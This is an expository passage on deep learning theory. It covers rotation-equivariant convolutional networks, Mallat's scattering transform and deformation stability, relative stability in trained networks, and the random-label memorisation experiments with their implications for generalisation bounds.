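3. **Convolve over position and orientation.** Filters in later layers have separate weights for each of the four orientations in the stack. A corner detector, for instance, can look for a "bright on the right" edge next to a "bright on top" edge. To find the same corner turned by 90°, the layer turns the filter's four planes and moves each one place along.
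4. **Pool over orientation.** After the last convolution, keep the largest of the four responses at each position. In the edge example this gives 1 for both images. Pooling over position as well then makes the output invariant.

In symbols, the third step computes

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σₕ Σₖ fₖ(h) ψₖ(g⁻¹h),

where g and h each stand for a position together with an orientation, k counts the channels, f is the incoming feature map and ψ is the filter. The proof of equivariance takes one substitution. Transforming the input by u replaces f(h) with f(u⁻¹h). Writing uh for h in the sum turns ψ(g⁻¹h) into ψ(g⁻¹uh), which equals ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹h). The new output at g is therefore the old output at u⁻¹g, so the output has undergone the same transformation as the input. ReLU acts on each value separately and preserves this, provided that the four orientations share one bias.

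Pooling over orientation after every layer would also give invariance, but later layers could no longer distinguish parallel edges from perpendicular ones. Cohen and Welling tested both approaches and a standard network on 62,000 randomly rotated handwritten digits. The standard network misclassified 5.03% of the test digits, a p4 network that pooled after every layer misclassified 3.21%, and one that pooled only at the end misclassified 2.28%. This last network had half as many filters per layer, which kept the number of weights about the same.

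Built-in rotation also helped on CIFAR-10, where objects are nearly always upright. Building in both rotations and reflections cut a 44-layer network's error from 9.45% to 6.46% without augmentation, and from 5.61% to 4.94% when both versions trained with flipped and shifted images. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) reports failing to reproduce these exact figures. Both networks had higher errors in its runs, but the equivariant one still had lower error than the other, at 8.06% against 13.10% without augmentation and 5.78% against 7.66% with it.

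### Angles between the quarter turns

A quarter turn moves every pixel of a square image exactly onto another pixel's position. This only reorders the pixel values, so the equations above hold exactly. A 30° turn puts most pixels between grid points, so software has to estimate the new values by interpolation, which loses detail. The filters have the same problem, since no exact 30° copy of a 3-by-3 filter exists on a square grid. Parts of the image also leave the frame. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) gives these boundary effects as the reason its networks' invariance error under rotation never reaches zero.

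Subsampling can break equivariance even to quarter turns. A stride of 2 on a row of four values keeps the first and third. After a half turn, those values are in the fourth and second positions, so the stride discards them. To preserve rotation equivariance, the set of sampled positions must map onto itself under rotation. Even then, because of aliasing, exact translation equivariance holds only for shifts by multiples of the stride.

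Invariance to quarter turns does not guarantee robustness to the small tilts in Engstrom and colleagues' test. When Yang and colleagues ran that test on CIFAR-10, Cohen and Welling's 44-layer network had a robust accuracy of 16.9%, against 9.5% for a standard 32-layer network. Training on random tilts and shifts raised these figures to 71.6% and 58.3%. The architecture helped, but the standard network reached a slightly higher 73.5% when trained with the invariance penalty.

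### What theory promises

Any function f becomes invariant to quarter turns if one averages its output over the four versions of an image:

f̄(x) = ¼ [f(x) + f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x)],

where r is a turn by 90°. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculated what this does to the risk R, the expected squared error on new data:

R(f) − R(f̄) = E‖f(X) − f̄(X)‖².

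The right-hand side is never negative, so averaging never raises the risk, and it lowers the risk whenever f is not invariant. Suppose the correct output is 1 and f returns 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 for the four orientations. The mean squared error is 0.115. The average output is 0.7, with a squared error of 0.09. The difference, 0.025, is the variance of the four outputs.

The result requires that the target is invariant, that the label noise has mean zero and is independent of the image, and that every orientation of an image is equally likely. Ordinary photographs violate the last condition. If the 0.9 belongs to the upright image and only upright images occur, averaging raises the squared error from 0.01 to 0.09. Microscope slides of tissue fit the theory better, and *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) applies p4 networks to them.

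For linear regression, Elesedy and Zaidi also worked out how the benefit depends on the amount of data. With n examples, d input values drawn from a standard normal distribution, noise variance σ² and n > d + 1, the expected gain is

σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1),

where dim A is the number of dimensions that invariance removes from the set of possible models. A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 values. Invariance to quarter turns forces groups of four pixels to share a weight, which leaves 256 free weights and removes 768. The gain is about 0.79σ² with 2,000 examples and 0.04σ² with 20,000, so the advantage fades as data accumulate.

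*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) studies a more flexible method, kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted measure of similarity to the training examples. The paper compares an ordinary similarity measure with one averaged over a group of G transformations. With enough data, averaging lowers the error bound as much as training the ordinary version on up to G times as many examples would. This result assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, that the transformations reorder the input values, and that the target is invariant and sufficiently smooth.

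The largest possible saving is therefore a factor of four for quarter turns and 1,024 for circular shifts of a 32-by-32 image, which may help explain why engineers build in shifts far more often than rotations. Bietti and colleagues contrast this with a result by Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), who let the dimension d grow along with the sample size. In that setting, building in invariance to circular shifts reduces the number of examples needed to learn a polynomial of degree ℓ by a factor of d, from about d^ℓ to about d^(ℓ−1).

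If the target is merely Lipschitz, reducing the number of examples needed by a factor of four, or even 1,024, makes no practical difference. The error in Bietti and colleagues' bound then shrinks like n^(−2/(d+1)), so with 1,024 input values, halving it takes about 10¹⁵⁴ times as many examples. Something other than these invariances must make real images learnable.

### Whether built-in rotation still pays

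Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, compared ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with a version equivariant to quarter turns. The equivariant version has features of the same size but 8.4 million weights instead of 50.3 million. They trained both from scratch on nine datasets, which ranged from about 3,300 to 262,000 images. The equivariant version was more accurate on all nine, by an average of 10.3 percentage points. The largest gain was on photographs of aircraft, where accuracy rose from 29.1% to 57.0%.

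The advantage shrank as the datasets grew. Hölzl and colleagues fitted the line

gain in points = 52.74 − 9.72 log₁₀ N,

where N is the number of training images. Each tenfold increase in data costs the equivariant network almost ten points of its lead, and the lines cross at about 267,000 images. That figure is an extrapolation from nine quite different datasets, just beyond the largest of them.

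When Hölzl and colleagues pretrained both networks on ImageNet's million-plus images and fine-tuned them on each dataset, the standard network outperformed the one with built-in rotation on all nine, by 2.8 points on average. Pretraining helped the standard network most on the datasets where built-in rotation had helped most, so the two seem to provide much the same benefit.

The gains in training from scratch seem to come from sharing weights across orientations, since a network that has learned to detect an edge in one direction can detect it in the other three without further learning. Invariance does not explain them. The best equivariant network passes all four orientations to its final layer without pooling them, and a quarter turn left only 69% of its answers unchanged, hardly more than the standard network's 66%. A version with guaranteed invariance was five points less accurate.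 Training the standard network on quarter-turned images made 90% of its answers stable but lowered its accuracy by 7.7 points, as one might expect when the test images are upright.

Some of the gain may also arise because a large standard network trains poorly on little data. With much smaller versions of both networks, the lead fell from 11.8 points to 4.8. Tissue slides, the least oriented data, did not benefit most and gained only 1.9 points. But they were also the largest dataset, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of symmetry from that of dataset size.

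In a similar test, vision transformers trained from scratch gained an average of 10.5 points. The decline with dataset size was weaker in this test and could have been due to chance.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, reached a more favourable conclusion on a different task. They trained transformers to predict how colliding three-dimensional objects move, with and without built-in equivariance to rotations, reflections and shifts. With limited data, the equivariant model did better, but augmentation closed the gap with enough training. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant model still had a lower error at every computing budget they tried, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. These budgets are theoretical counts, however. Training times for the same count could differ by a factor of ten, and the equivariant code used the hardware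 less efficiently.

The two studies differ in how well the symmetry fits the task. The laws of motion are the same in every direction, so a rotated collision is as valid an example as the original. Photographs of upside-down aircraft are rare, however, and a network that treats all orientations alike loses information about which way is up. Brehmer and colleagues point out that developers of some prominent models of protein structure chose augmentation over built-in equivariance, even though molecules have no preferred orientation either.

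A compromise is to make equivariance adjustable. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* describes a way to add approximate equivariance to pretrained networks by fine-tuning. On ImageNet, the method improved accuracy and invariance for a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, one of them DINOv2, though accuracy still fell as rotations grew larger.

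## Smooth deformations in theory and in trained networks

Shifts and rotations move every part of an image in the same way, but most natural variation is less uniform. For example, two handwritten 5s may differ in the length of one stroke and the curve of another. Deformations describe such changes with a displacement τ that varies with position, and a good representation should be stable to them.

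### Why Fourier magnitudes fail

Mallat's *Group Invariant Scattering* (2011) explains why Fourier magnitudes, though invariant to shifts, are unstable under stretching. Stretching multiplies every frequency by the same factor, so the highest frequencies move furthest. A 2% stretch moves a component at frequency 10 to about 9.8 and one at 1,000 to about 980. If the second component occupies a band 10 wide, its new band doesn't overlap the old one. The stretched signal then looks as different from the original as an unrelated one would. Since frequencies can be arbitrarily high, no constant can bound the change for all signals.

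Bruna and Mallat (2012) point out in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* that aligning each image to a landmark before comparing it has the same weakness. They add that Fourier magnitudes discard too much information. For example, a single bright point and a wave of steadily rising frequency have the same constant Fourier magnitude.

Wavelets solve the stretching problem by using frequency bands that widen in proportion to their frequency. A wavelet is a short burst of oscillation, and a wavelet transform convolves the image with copies of one wavelet at different sizes and angles. If each band spans an octave, the component at 1,000 might lie in a band from 700 to 1,400, where a move of 20 hardly matters, and the component at 10 might lie in a band from 7 to 14, where the same is true of a move of 0.2.

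### Building the scattering transform

A wavelet transform is equivariant to shifts, so it needs another step to become invariant. Mallat's scattering transform adds this step while keeping the stability of wavelets. Its steps are easiest to follow on a signal made of two waves, a strong one at frequency 100 and a weaker one at 110.

1. Convolve the signal with a wavelet whose band contains both frequencies. Both waves pass through. Averaging the result now would give an invariant number, but that number would always be zero, because a wavelet's positive and negative parts cancel.
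2. Take the modulus. The wavelet's output at each position is a complex number, and the modulus keeps its size and drops its phase. The two waves interfere, so the size rises and falls at frequency 10, the difference between 100 and 110, just as two slightly mistuned strings produce a slow beat. The average is now positive.
3. Average over a window of width 2^J. The result records how much activity the band contains near each position, and it barely changes under shifts much smaller than the window. A wide window also erases the beat.
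4. Return to the output of step 2 and apply a second set of wavelets. One whose band contains frequency 10 recovers the beat. Take the modulus and average again, and repeat for as many layers as needed.

A second-layer output for the image x is therefore

| |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂ | ∗ φ_J,

where ψ₁ and ψ₂ are wavelets and φ_J is the averaging filter.

Bruna and Mallat require the operation in step 2 to give the same result whether it is applied before or after a deformation, which forces it to act on each position separately. They also require it to preserve the signal's norm and never increase the distance between two signals. Only the modulus meets these conditions, up to a constant phase factor.

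The result is a convolutional network with fixed filters that produces outputs at every layer. Since the modulus moves energy to lower frequencies, only sequences of wavelets with decreasing frequency matter. With wavelets at six angles and three sizes, the network produces one average of the image, 18 first-layer outputs and 108 second-layer outputs, or 127 maps in total. On Caltech-101 photographs, three layers capture about 99% of the energy.

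### The four properties

Mallat proved four properties of the transform:

- Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Together the wavelets and the averaging filter preserve the image's energy, and the modulus never increases a difference, because ||a| − |b|| ≤ |a − b|.
- The effect of any fixed shift tends to zero as the averaging window grows.
- For suitable wavelets, the outputs of all layers together have the same energy as the image. *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* (2026) notes a later proof that, for some inputs, the energy may take arbitrarily long to emerge as the layers accumulate.
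- It is stable to deformation.

For the outputs of the first m layers, counting the plain average of the image as one, the deformation bound is

‖S(x_τ) − S(x)‖ ≤ C m ‖x‖ ( ‖τ‖∞ / 2^J + max(J, 1) ‖∇τ‖∞ + ‖Hτ‖∞ ).

Here x_τ is the deformed image and C is a constant. The first term is the largest displacement divided by the width of the averaging window. The second contains the gradient of the displacement, which measures local stretching, shearing and turning. The third contains the second derivative, which measures how abruptly the stretching varies across the image.

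Suppose an image 224 pixels wide stretches horizontally by 2% about its centre, and the window is 32 pixels wide, so J = 5. The edges move by 2.24 pixels, so the first term is 0.07. The gradient is 0.02 everywhere, so the second term is 0.10. The third term is zero because the stretching is uniform. A pure shift of two pixels would contribute only to the first term, adding about 0.06, and a wider window would reduce that.

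Widening the window also increases J in the second term. For images of limited extent, Mallat replaces J with a constant that depends on the image's size. He also proves that a stretch by a fraction s changes the full transform by at least about s‖x‖/2, so no bound of a smaller order could hold for stretches.

Later work has refined the theorem. *Group-invariant max filtering* (2022) obtains a similar bound for a different kind of feature, the largest response of a template over all shifts, and this bound has no second-derivative term. *On Generalizations of the Nonwindowed Scattering Transform* (2022) extends stability from signals with finite energy, ∫|x|², to signals with finite ∫|x|^q for any 1 < q ≤ 2. It leaves q = 1 open but suggests that stability probably fails there.

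*Random Dyadic Shift Scattering* (Chung, 2026) examines how the bound depends on the number of scales. It studies a related transform that is untrained and one-dimensional, with wavelets placed on a grid. Averaging over random positions of the grid gives a stability constant that does not grow with the number of scales, if the wavelets and the deformation are smooth enough. On a single fixed grid, the error can grow with the square root of the number of scales. Chung's calculations indicate such growth for two common wavelets at stretches of 5%, 10% and 20%.

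### Bounds that do not depend on the architecture

Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, found a much simpler route to a deformation bound. If a map Φ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, then

‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ ‖x_τ − x‖.

It is then enough to show that the deformation changes the image only slightly. For images with no frequencies above R, they prove that the right-hand side is at most C R ‖τ‖∞ ‖x‖. As long as the filters are rescaled so that no layer amplifies its input, this covers ReLU, average pooling and learned filters, but not max pooling.

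Sharp edges contain very high frequencies, so R is large for most photographs and the bound is useless. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Cartoon Functions* (2016) therefore considers images made of smooth regions separated by curved edges and proves a bound that grows as a power of the displacement. Moving an edge by four pixels instead of one changes four times as many pixel values, which doubles the ℓ2 distance.

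The bound is general enough to apply equally to a map that returns the image unchanged, so it cannot explain why a convolutional network would be more stable than raw pixels. It is also the same for a uniform shift as for an uneven deformation with the same maximum displacement, whereas Mallat's bound for a shift tends to zero as the window grows.

Wiatowski and Bölcskei's separate theorem for shifts does depend on the architecture. The effect of a shift on layer n is at most proportional to the size of the shift divided by the product of all pooling factors up to that layer. Five layers that each pool by a factor of 2 reduce the bound 32-fold. Azulay and Weiss, however, found that deeper layers of trained networks were less invariant to shifts. The two results are compatible because Wiatowski and Bölcskei model subsampling as shrinking a continuous image, which loses no information and so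 causes no aliasing.

Alberto Bietti and Julien Mairal's kernel analysis of 2019 separates the contributions of architecture and training. A kernel is a measure of similarity between images that corresponds to a fixed representation Φ. If a network's score f(x) is the inner product of Φ(x) with a vector of learned weights w, then

|f(x_τ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖.

Training determines the first factor, and the architecture determines the second, for which one can prove a bound like Mallat's. A network with a stable architecture may therefore still be very sensitive if its learned weights are large.

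### Thinner channels and rougher deformations

Curvelets, shearlets and similar systems divide the frequencies of an image into thinner channels than wavelets do. These channels distinguish directions more finely and represent curved edges efficiently. *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering*, from July 2026, proves that this finer directional resolution reduces stability.

In its framework, a channel at frequency 2^j has a width of about 2^(βj), with β between 0 and 1. A deformation with gradient ε moves a component at frequency 2^j by about ε2^j, so it can push the component into a neighbouring channel when ε is about 2^(−(1−β)j). With β = ½, a deformation of about 3% is enough at a frequency of 1,024, where a channel is 32 wide, and 0.1% is enough at a frequency of about one million. Wavelets, which have β = 1, avoid this sensitivity because the deformation needed does not shrink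 as the frequency rises.

Thinner channels can still give stable representations if the input images are smooth enough. One measure of smoothness, the Sobolev norm of order s, weights components at high frequency ξ by about |ξ|^s. The required order is exactly 1 − β. At that order, a bound proportional to the size of the deformation holds, while below it there are deformations for which no such bound can hold. For β = ½ the requirement is s = ½, which an image with perfectly sharp edges just fails to meet.

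The paper also compares this result with a general bound that holds for any map with a Lipschitz constant of 1. At the required smoothness with β = ½, making a deformation 100 times smaller reduces the general bound by a factor of 10 and the scattering bound by a factor of 100. At β = 0, where all channels are equally wide, both bounds require s = 1 and the scattering architecture has no such advantage.

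The deformation must also be smooth. Mallat assumed that τ has a bounded second derivative, but Nicola and Trapasso showed in 2023 that smoothness of any order γ above 1 is enough for wavelet scattering. Smoothness of this order means that τ has a gradient and that the gradient does not vary too abruptly. They found instabilities below order 1, where τ need not have a gradient.

### What the theorems leave out

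Mallat's theorem relies on wavelets whose frequency bands widen as frequency increases, and nothing forces trained filters to have this property. Wiatowski and Bölcskei's theorem covers trained filters once they are rescaled. But rescaling also shrinks the differences between class scores, so it does not make the predicted class harder to change.

The theorems also cover only moderate deformations. Mallat states his result for gradients up to ½, and Wiatowski and Bölcskei correct the limit to ¼ for two-dimensional images. A rotation by θ has a gradient whose largest entry is sin θ, so the corrected limit allows rotations of up to about 14°. Engstrom and colleagues test rotations of up to 30°, well beyond that limit.

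The theorems also do not cover accuracy. Preserving an image's energy stops the representation from collapsing to zero, but images of different classes may still have similar representations. Only experiments can show whether a stable representation is useful for classification.

Bruna and Mallat tested this on MNIST's handwritten digits. They computed fixed features, passed them to two standard classifiers and compared the results with those of a convolutional network whose filters were all learned. The table gives the percentage of test digits misclassified, using the better of the two classifiers for each set of fixed features.

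| Training images | Raw pixels | Local Fourier magnitudes | Scattering, one layer | Scattering, two layers | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 14.5 | 7.35 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 7.18 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 3.74 | 2.35 | 2.3 | 3.21 |
| 10,000 | 3.11 | 1.65 | 1.23 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 60,000 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

Scattering's advantage is clearest when training images are scarce, because it does not have to learn stability from them. With all 60,000 images, the difference between 0.43% and 0.53% is ten digits out of 10,000, too few to rank the two methods. Like scattering, the Fourier features are insensitive to small shifts, but they are unstable to deformation, and their error is almost twice that of two-layer scattering. The theory would predict this gap, although scattering also retains more information.

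On randomly rotated digits, a scattering network misclassified 4.4% of images and a trained convolutional network 8.8%. Cohen and Welling's network, which has quarter-turn rotations built in, later reduced the error to 2.28%. On photographs of 61 materials under varying light and viewing angle, a two-layer scattering network had an error of 0.2%, and a Fourier spectrum 1%.

Scattering suits digits and textures because much of their variation comes from shifts, deformations and random fluctuation. Bruna and Mallat concede that images of everyday objects, such as those in Caltech-101, vary in more complex ways, which a representation has to learn from data. They suggest using scattering for the first two layers of a network and training the rest.

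### Measuring stability in trained networks

Mallat and Bruna also proposed that ordinary networks become stable to deformation during training, and that this is why they classify well. *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (Petrini, Favero and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea. Most earlier experiments had cropped images or given them unusual borders, so they could not separate the effect of smooth deformation from the effect of missing or unfamiliar content.

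Petrini and colleagues instead drew random deformations that keep the frame of the image fixed. With positions u and v running from 0 to 1, the horizontal displacement is

τ_u = Σ C_ij sin(iπu) sin(jπv),

summed over positive whole numbers i and j with i² + j² ≤ c². Each C_ij is a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance T/(i² + j²). The vertical displacement has the same form with its own random numbers. T controls the size of the deformation, and c controls how finely it can vary. For c = 3, the value used in the main comparison, only four waves qualify in each direction, so the deformations are broad and gentle. Petrini and colleagues set T so that a typical pixel near the centre moved by about one pixel. Much smaller movements would mostly have tested the method of interpolation.

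They then compared the effect of these deformations with that of random noise:

R_f = median ‖f(x_τ) − f(x)‖² / median ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖².

Here f is the network's output and η is noise whose ℓ2 length equals the average pixel change caused by the deformations. If R_f is 1, the network is as sensitive to smooth deformations as to noise of the same size. If R_f is 0.01, deformations typically change the output a tenth as much as noise does, because the formula squares the changes in output.

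R_f was close to 1 for every architecture tested before training. Training reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.1 for ResNets and EfficientNets, two families of modern convolutional networks, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Shifting, cropping and flipping the training images made little difference. LeNet, a much older convolutional network, reached only about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets tested. In a fully connected network, training raised R_f.

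On CIFAR-10, Petrini and colleagues compared 15 architectures and found that test error closely followed

test error ≈ 0.2 √R_f.

According to this formula, a network with R_f = 0.01 misclassifies about 2% of test images, and one with R_f = 0.25 about 10%. The correlation between the logarithms of R_f and test error was 0.97. Test error was much more closely related to R_f than to depth or the presence of skip connections, which let signals bypass layers.

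The correlation does not prove that relative stability causes accuracy. The 15 architectures range from simple fully connected networks to EfficientNets, and any property that improved along with network design would correlate with error to some degree. Pretraining EfficientNetB0 on ImageNet lowered both its error and its R_f on CIFAR-10 with the architecture unchanged, but pretraining changes much else. R_f describes a network's response to typical deformations, so a network with a low R_f may still fail on a deformation that an attacker has chosen.

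### Why absolute stability predicts little

Mallat's theorem bounds the numerator of R_f, the change that a deformation causes. Petrini and colleagues found that this change alone, measured relative to the difference between the outputs for two random test images, predicts accuracy much less well than R_f. With more training images, sensitivity to deformations rose for some combinations of network and dataset and fell for others, while sensitivity to noise rose in every case they tested.

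Suppose two networks respond equally weakly to deformations, with a squared change of 0.002 on this relative scale. The first is stable only because it responds weakly to everything, so noise also causes a change of 0.002. Its R_f is therefore 1, and the formula predicts an error of 20%. In the second network, noise causes a change of 0.2, which gives an R_f of 0.01 and a predicted error of 2%.

A good classifier must change its output sharply between classes. Petrini and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which the label depends on a single coordinate. Two points with different labels may be close together in that coordinate and far apart in the others. A network that ignores the other coordinates can fit both points only if its output has a steep slope in the relevant one. The slope is then steep everywhere on the class boundary, which improves accuracy but makes the network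 more sensitive to noise.

### How networks learn relative stability

Networks need data to learn relative stability. On CIFAR-10, R_f began to fall only after about 1,000 training images. For ResNets, it then fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of images over part of the range. EfficientNets did not follow this pattern clearly. The artificial example behaves like the ResNets, because the weights on irrelevant coordinates shrink as more examples average out the sampling noise.

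Before training, R_f is about 1 at every depth. After training, it falls steadily from layer to layer, so no single layer accounts for the improvement. Pooling is not essential for this improvement. Petrini and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ruderman and colleagues in which stability to deformation improved during training, especially in networks without pooling layers.

*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) compares architectures. Shallow fully connected networks can learn to ignore a fixed direction in the input, such as a corner pixel that never affects the label. But a deformation moves different images in different directions, and these networks become less stable to deformations as they train. A kernel method that learns no features may do better on tasks that require this stability.

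Petrini also studies artificial hierarchical data, in which small features combine into larger ones. Each feature has several interchangeable forms, just as an eye can look different from one dog to the next. Deep networks learn layer by layer to treat these forms alike, so they can learn the task from far fewer examples than shallow networks need.

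## Fitting random labels

A network can learn that different forms of an eye mean the same thing only because the training labels depend on what the images show. Zhang and colleagues removed that dependence by assigning labels at random, and changed nothing else. One image of a dog might be labelled "airplane" and the next "truck". Each image kept its label throughout training, so the network could fit the labels, but nothing it learned by fitting them could help it classify new images.

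### Six versions of the data

The experiment compared the original data with five corrupted versions:

- **True labels.** The original data.
- **Partially corrupted labels.** Each image receives a random class with probability p and otherwise keeps its label.
- **Random labels.** Every image receives a random class.
- **Shuffled pixels.** The same random rearrangement of pixels applies to every training and test image.
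- **Random pixels.** Each image has its own random rearrangement.
- **Gaussian noise.** Random numbers with the same mean and variance as the original pixels replace every image.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet (an older convolutional network), and fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 neurons. On ImageNet, they trained the full-size Inception V3. They didn't retune any settings for the random labels. The table gives accuracy in percent without weight decay, augmentation or similar aids.

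| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 100 | 82.00 | 100 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
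| Inception V3 (ImageNet) | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The networks trained on random labels did no better on new images than random guessing, which scores 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so nothing they learned carried over. Yet Inception V3 had fitted about 1.2 million arbitrary labels on the ImageNet training set.

The networks could also fit images of pure noise. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The loss took longer to start falling, but then fell quickly. It started falling sooner for random pixels and Gaussian noise than for photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same category, which makes them easier to label differently.

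With partially corrupted labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, but test error rose steadily towards 90% as the corruption level p approached 1. At intermediate levels, they learned the remaining signal and also fitted the wrong labels.

### What regularisers change

Regularisers are additions to training that discourage overfitting, such as weight decay, augmentation and dropout. Dropout sets a random selection of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step. If regularisers were the reason networks generalise, one would expect them to prevent memorisation and networks trained without them to fail on new images.

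Regularisation mostly did not prevent the networks from fitting random labels. With weight decay at its default strength, the small Inception and the three-layer fully connected network still fitted all the random CIFAR-10 labels, and the one-layer network fitted 99.21%. After longer training, Inception fitted 99.93% with random crops and 99.28% with random flips and rotations. On ImageNet, weight decay and dropout together lowered training accuracy on random labels only from 95.20% to 91.18%. However, AlexNet failed to converge on random labels with weight decay turned on.

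With true labels, regularisers helped but were not essential. Inception V3's test accuracy on ImageNet was 77.84% with all three regularisers, 72.95% with augmentation alone and 59.80% with none. The 18-point loss matters a great deal in practice, but 59.80% is still about 600 times the accuracy of random guessing.

The AlexNet result may be less odd than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues tested weight decay only at each network's default strength. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) varied the strength of several regularisers on CIFAR-10. It found that dropout could make it substantially harder for networks to fit random labels, with little effect on accuracy for real data. Weight decay and added noise were less effective.

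### Why three classical measures fail

Learning theory traditionally explains a small generalisation gap by showing that the model is not too flexible. The random-label experiment undermines three standard versions of this explanation.

**Rademacher complexity** measures how well a class of functions H can match random labels. Take n images and toss a coin for each, which gives σᵢ = +1 or −1. Find the function in H that agrees best with the coins, then average over all possible tosses:

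R̂ₙ(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

Suppose every function outputs +1 or −1. A class with only one function has complexity 0, because its agreements and disagreements with the coin tosses cancel on average. A class with two functions, "always +1" and "always −1", has complexity ½ on two images, because one of the functions matches both tosses when the tosses are the same, and both functions score 0 when the tosses differ. On 50,000 images, the complexity of this class is only about 0.004. A class that can match every sequence of tosses has complexity 1.

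For problems with two classes, a standard theorem states that with high probability every function in H satisfies

test error ≤ training error + R̂ₙ(H) + a term of order 1/√n.

A network that fits random labels perfectly attains the largest possible agreement with them. Zhang and colleagues used ten or a thousand classes, but they expect the same behaviour with two, so R̂ₙ(H) ≈ 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the test error is at most 100%. The same bound applies to the network trained on true labels, because H contains every function the architecture can compute, whatever the labels.

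**VC dimension**, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way with two labels. Straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For a class of dimension D, the generalisation gap is at most about

√(2D ln(en/D) / n).

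A class with D well below n/2 can produce only a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ labellings, so fitting a random one is strong evidence that D is at least about n/2, though it doesn't prove that the network can fit all of them. At D = n/2 the bound is 1.3, which is uninformative because the gap between two error rates can't exceed 1.

**Uniform stability** is a property of the training algorithm rather than the class of functions. An algorithm has stability β if replacing one example in any training set never changes the loss on any image by more than β. The expected gap is then at most β. Suppose two training sets differ only in the label of one image, which is "dog" in the first and "truck" in the second. An algorithm that interpolates its training data produces a network that predicts "dog" when trained on the first set and "truck" when trained on the second. If "dog" is correct, the error on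 that image goes from 0 to 1, so β = 1 and the bound is again useless. Because β covers every possible training set, it is 1 even when the actual labels are all correct.

The experiment rules out any explanation based on a measure that has the same value for true and random labels. Measures that depend on the data or the learned weights remain possible, since they can differ between the two cases. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, write that training performance may reveal "nothing at all" about performance on new examples. Accuracy on held-out images, however, does predict accuracy on further images from the same source, as *Why Don’t Today’s Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?* points out. With 10,000 test images, the margin of error is at most about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

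### A small network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that fitting arbitrary labels takes surprisingly few weights. For any n distinct inputs of d numbers each, some two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights produces any desired list of n outputs. It has the form

c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max{a·x − bⱼ, 0},

where a·x is the weighted sum of the input values, with weights a.

1. Choose the d weights in a so that a·x is different for every input. Almost any random choice works. Each image is now a single number.
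2. Sort these numbers and put one threshold bⱼ just below each of them. The smallest number then activates only the first neuron, the next activates the first two, and so on.
3. Solve for the output weights wⱼ in the same order. Each new weight sets the output for one more input without changing the earlier ones.

Suppose the three numbers are 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are 1, −1 and 1. The equations are

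0.5w₁ = 1,
1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = −1,
2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1.

The first equation gives w₁ = 2. The second becomes 3 + 0.5w₂ = −1, so w₂ = −8. The third becomes 5 − 12 + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 16. The network gives the correct label at all three points, but its outputs elsewhere, such as 11 at 4, are by-products of the construction.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so the construction needs 103,072 weights. The small Inception network has 16 times as many. A deeper version of the construction spreads the neurons over k layers, each about n/k wide.

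This proof shows that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent might never find them. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the 2021 republication of the paper, therefore distinguishes what a network can represent from its effective capacity, the set of functions that training reaches. The random-label experiment shows that the effective capacity is also large enough to memorise the training set.

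### Patterns before noise

A network that can memorise random labels might still learn real data differently. To look for differences, Arpit and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST for one pass through the data, from 100 random starting points, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 images. With real data, the network classified many images correctly in almost every run and others wrongly in almost every run. With random noise as input, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would produce. Some real images are easy because they share patterns with many others, and noise has no such patterns.

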